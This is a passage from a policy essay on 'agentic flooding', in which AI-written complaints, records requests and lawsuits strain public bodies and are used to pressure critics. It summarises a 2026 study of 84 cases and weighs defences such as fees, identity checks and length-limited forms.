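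The price is below the $7,000 that an AI-assisted suit costs in the property company example, and the buyer stays anonymous. This trade is also the clearest evidence so far for part of the fourth premise, because it shows that people will pay a business to make legal claims against critics. The published reports do not show whether the sellers use AI. The outlets that OCCRP describes got their accounts back, but they are professional newsrooms, and a patient whose only video about a clinic disappeared might not know how to object.

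### Complaints and records requests

If a doctor publicly criticises a chain of clinics, the chain's supporters might send forty complaints about her to her professional body. Staff have to read them all, and she may have to answer each one they do not reject immediately. She usually cannot recover the cost of answering, and anti-SLAPP laws would rarely help her because they mostly cover lawsuits. Kamal tried a similar tactic when he complained about Neidle to data protection regulators in two countries.

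Records requests put pressure on the critic's employer. A public university generally has to search its files when somebody asks for a researcher's emails about a company. Like OpenAI's subpoenas, such a request takes one sentence to write and may take days to answer, but the sender doesn't need a court case first. A company could also send requests and complaints to an agency investigating it. If the same small team handled the requests and the investigation, answering the requests would delay the investigation.

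British public bodies have some defences. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* describes them, including a limit on the cost of answering a request and a right to refuse vexatious or repeated ones. For a university, the limit works out at 18 hours of staff time, and the university can add together related requests from people acting in concert. It could easily refuse twenty ten-hour requests from one person, but if they came under twenty unconnected names, it would have to spend 200 hours on them unless it could show that somebody had organised them. Under official guidance, whether a request is vexatious depends on its burden, motive and value, whoever or whatever wrote it.

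### Where AI may already be overloading public bodies

Agentic flooding is a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public body that is caused by AI and strains the body's capacity. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for it in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from health to tax. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. Further model calls gathered evidence on most of them, and a human reviewer decided which to keep. A case had to meet three conditions:

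- There was a specific way in which AI could make the service cheaper to use.
- Official statements or another good source showed that demand had changed accordingly.
- The public body or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

The researchers kept 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions. Nineteen concerned courts and legal services, and ten concerned regulatory complaints. Requests had become longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and half showed both changes. In 87%, the main cause appeared to be cheap, legally sophisticated text from a language model. People still did most of the other steps by hand, and the researchers saw no sign yet of AI agents navigating government websites on their own.

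Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some submissions were more than 4,000 pages long. There is no evidence that AI has improved claimants' chances of winning.

Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles unfair dismissal and other workplace disputes, estimates that its workload has grown by 70% in three years, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026). It received 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole previous financial year. At that rate, the full-year total would be about 52,800, or 20% more than the year before. The commission blames AI only in part, and also mentions tight budgets and a growing number of people who represent themselves. It has drafted guidance that would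 require people to disclose their use of AI, and is testing a system in which senior staff try to settle disputes early. In New Zealand, a tribunal awarded $80 to a tenant who had used AI to claim $40,000 over problems that included a broken dryer.

Schmitz and colleagues say their method cannot show that AI caused any of the surges. Only 25 of the 84 cases came with figures over time, and some of the plotted increases began before ChatGPT existed. They argue that officials and outside observers in so many places are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. But officials in different countries read much the same news about AI, and an agency with a backlog may find it easier to blame a new technology than its own procedures. The 84 cases out of 2,288 also don't show that about 4% of services are affected, since many surges may have gone unnoticed or never been publicly explained.

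Most people in these cases acted in good faith. A few cases involved organised hostile campaigns, notably mass records requests and challenges to voter registrations in the United States. None of the paper's ten illustrative cases involves a company overwhelming the regulator examining it.

### Reducing demand or adding capacity

Governments had responded in 56% of the cases, mostly with small steps such as guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues sort the possible responses into those that suppress demand and those that add capacity. They expect governments to suppress demand in a crisis because that is quicker, though usually less fair. The last column of the table goes beyond their paper, with estimates of how each response would work against someone who sends requests in order to cause harm.

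| Response | Speed | Fairness | Effect on a hostile sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, identity checks, limits per person | Fast | Deters poorer and less digitally skilled people most | Fees do little, limits do more |
| Smaller benefits or narrower eligibility | Often needs a new law | Hurts people with genuine claims | Almost none |
| Redesigned services with structured forms | Often years | Can make access easier | Good, if forms limit length |
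| AI that sorts or processes requests | Small tools are already in use | Risks bias and unexplained decisions | Good, if it works before the critic must reply |

Australia's government considered bringing back fees for records requests after officials described a surge of AI-written requests. A $30 fee might stop a pensioner from asking why a local clinic had closed, but a company that wanted to keep a regulator busy could send a hundred requests for $3,000, less than one AI-assisted lawsuit cost in the earlier example.

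Limits per person, by contrast, would stop one person from sending a hundred requests but would hardly reduce a surge from a hundred thousand people who each sent one. They also depend on knowing who the sender is. In one public consultation, Japan's authorities blocked submissions by internet address, which a determined sender can change. A verified digital identity is harder to fake, though a company could still ask its employees or customers to lend their names. Identity checks may also deter a nurse who wants to report her own hospital.

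Cutting benefits can discourage a person who hopes to receive money. It would not discourage someone who wants only to waste the agency's time.

The paper's three recommendations are for governments to do the following before a surge arrives:

- audit which services are most exposed
- build digital identity into those services
- establish which responses the law allows

The third would help against either kind of sender, because an agency that isn't sure it may refuse a request will probably answer it. However, the audit could miss some services that are at risk. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk where a successful request is worth money and paperwork once deterred people from making one, as with tax returns and court claims. A professional body's complaints procedure would rank low on that test because it pays the sender nothing. Yet a clinic that wants a doctor to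 stop talking may gain a lot from a six-month investigation. Auditors should therefore also ask who would gain if the service slowed down or if somebody had to defend themselves in it.

mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by a charity that runs a British website for records requests, recommends publishing each answer so that the next person doesn't have to ask. This should work well for an honest surge, in which many people want to know the same thing. A hostile sender could use AI to ask a slightly different question every time. mySociety also notes that Britain's information regulator uses public benefit to decide which complaints about records requests to handle first. That would push many hostile complaints to the back of the queue, and nobody would have to prove the sender's motive.

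A short form with a strict length limit would help with long complaints from both honest and hostile senders, and an agency could introduce one faster than it could rebuild a whole service. An office can read forty 300-word complaints in an afternoon, but forty 4,000-page complaints could occupy it for months. The professional body could then reject baseless complaints before asking the doctor for a response, and deal with duplicates together. Similarly, before removing a news report over a copyright claim, hosts could check the date of the supposed original against an independent web archive.
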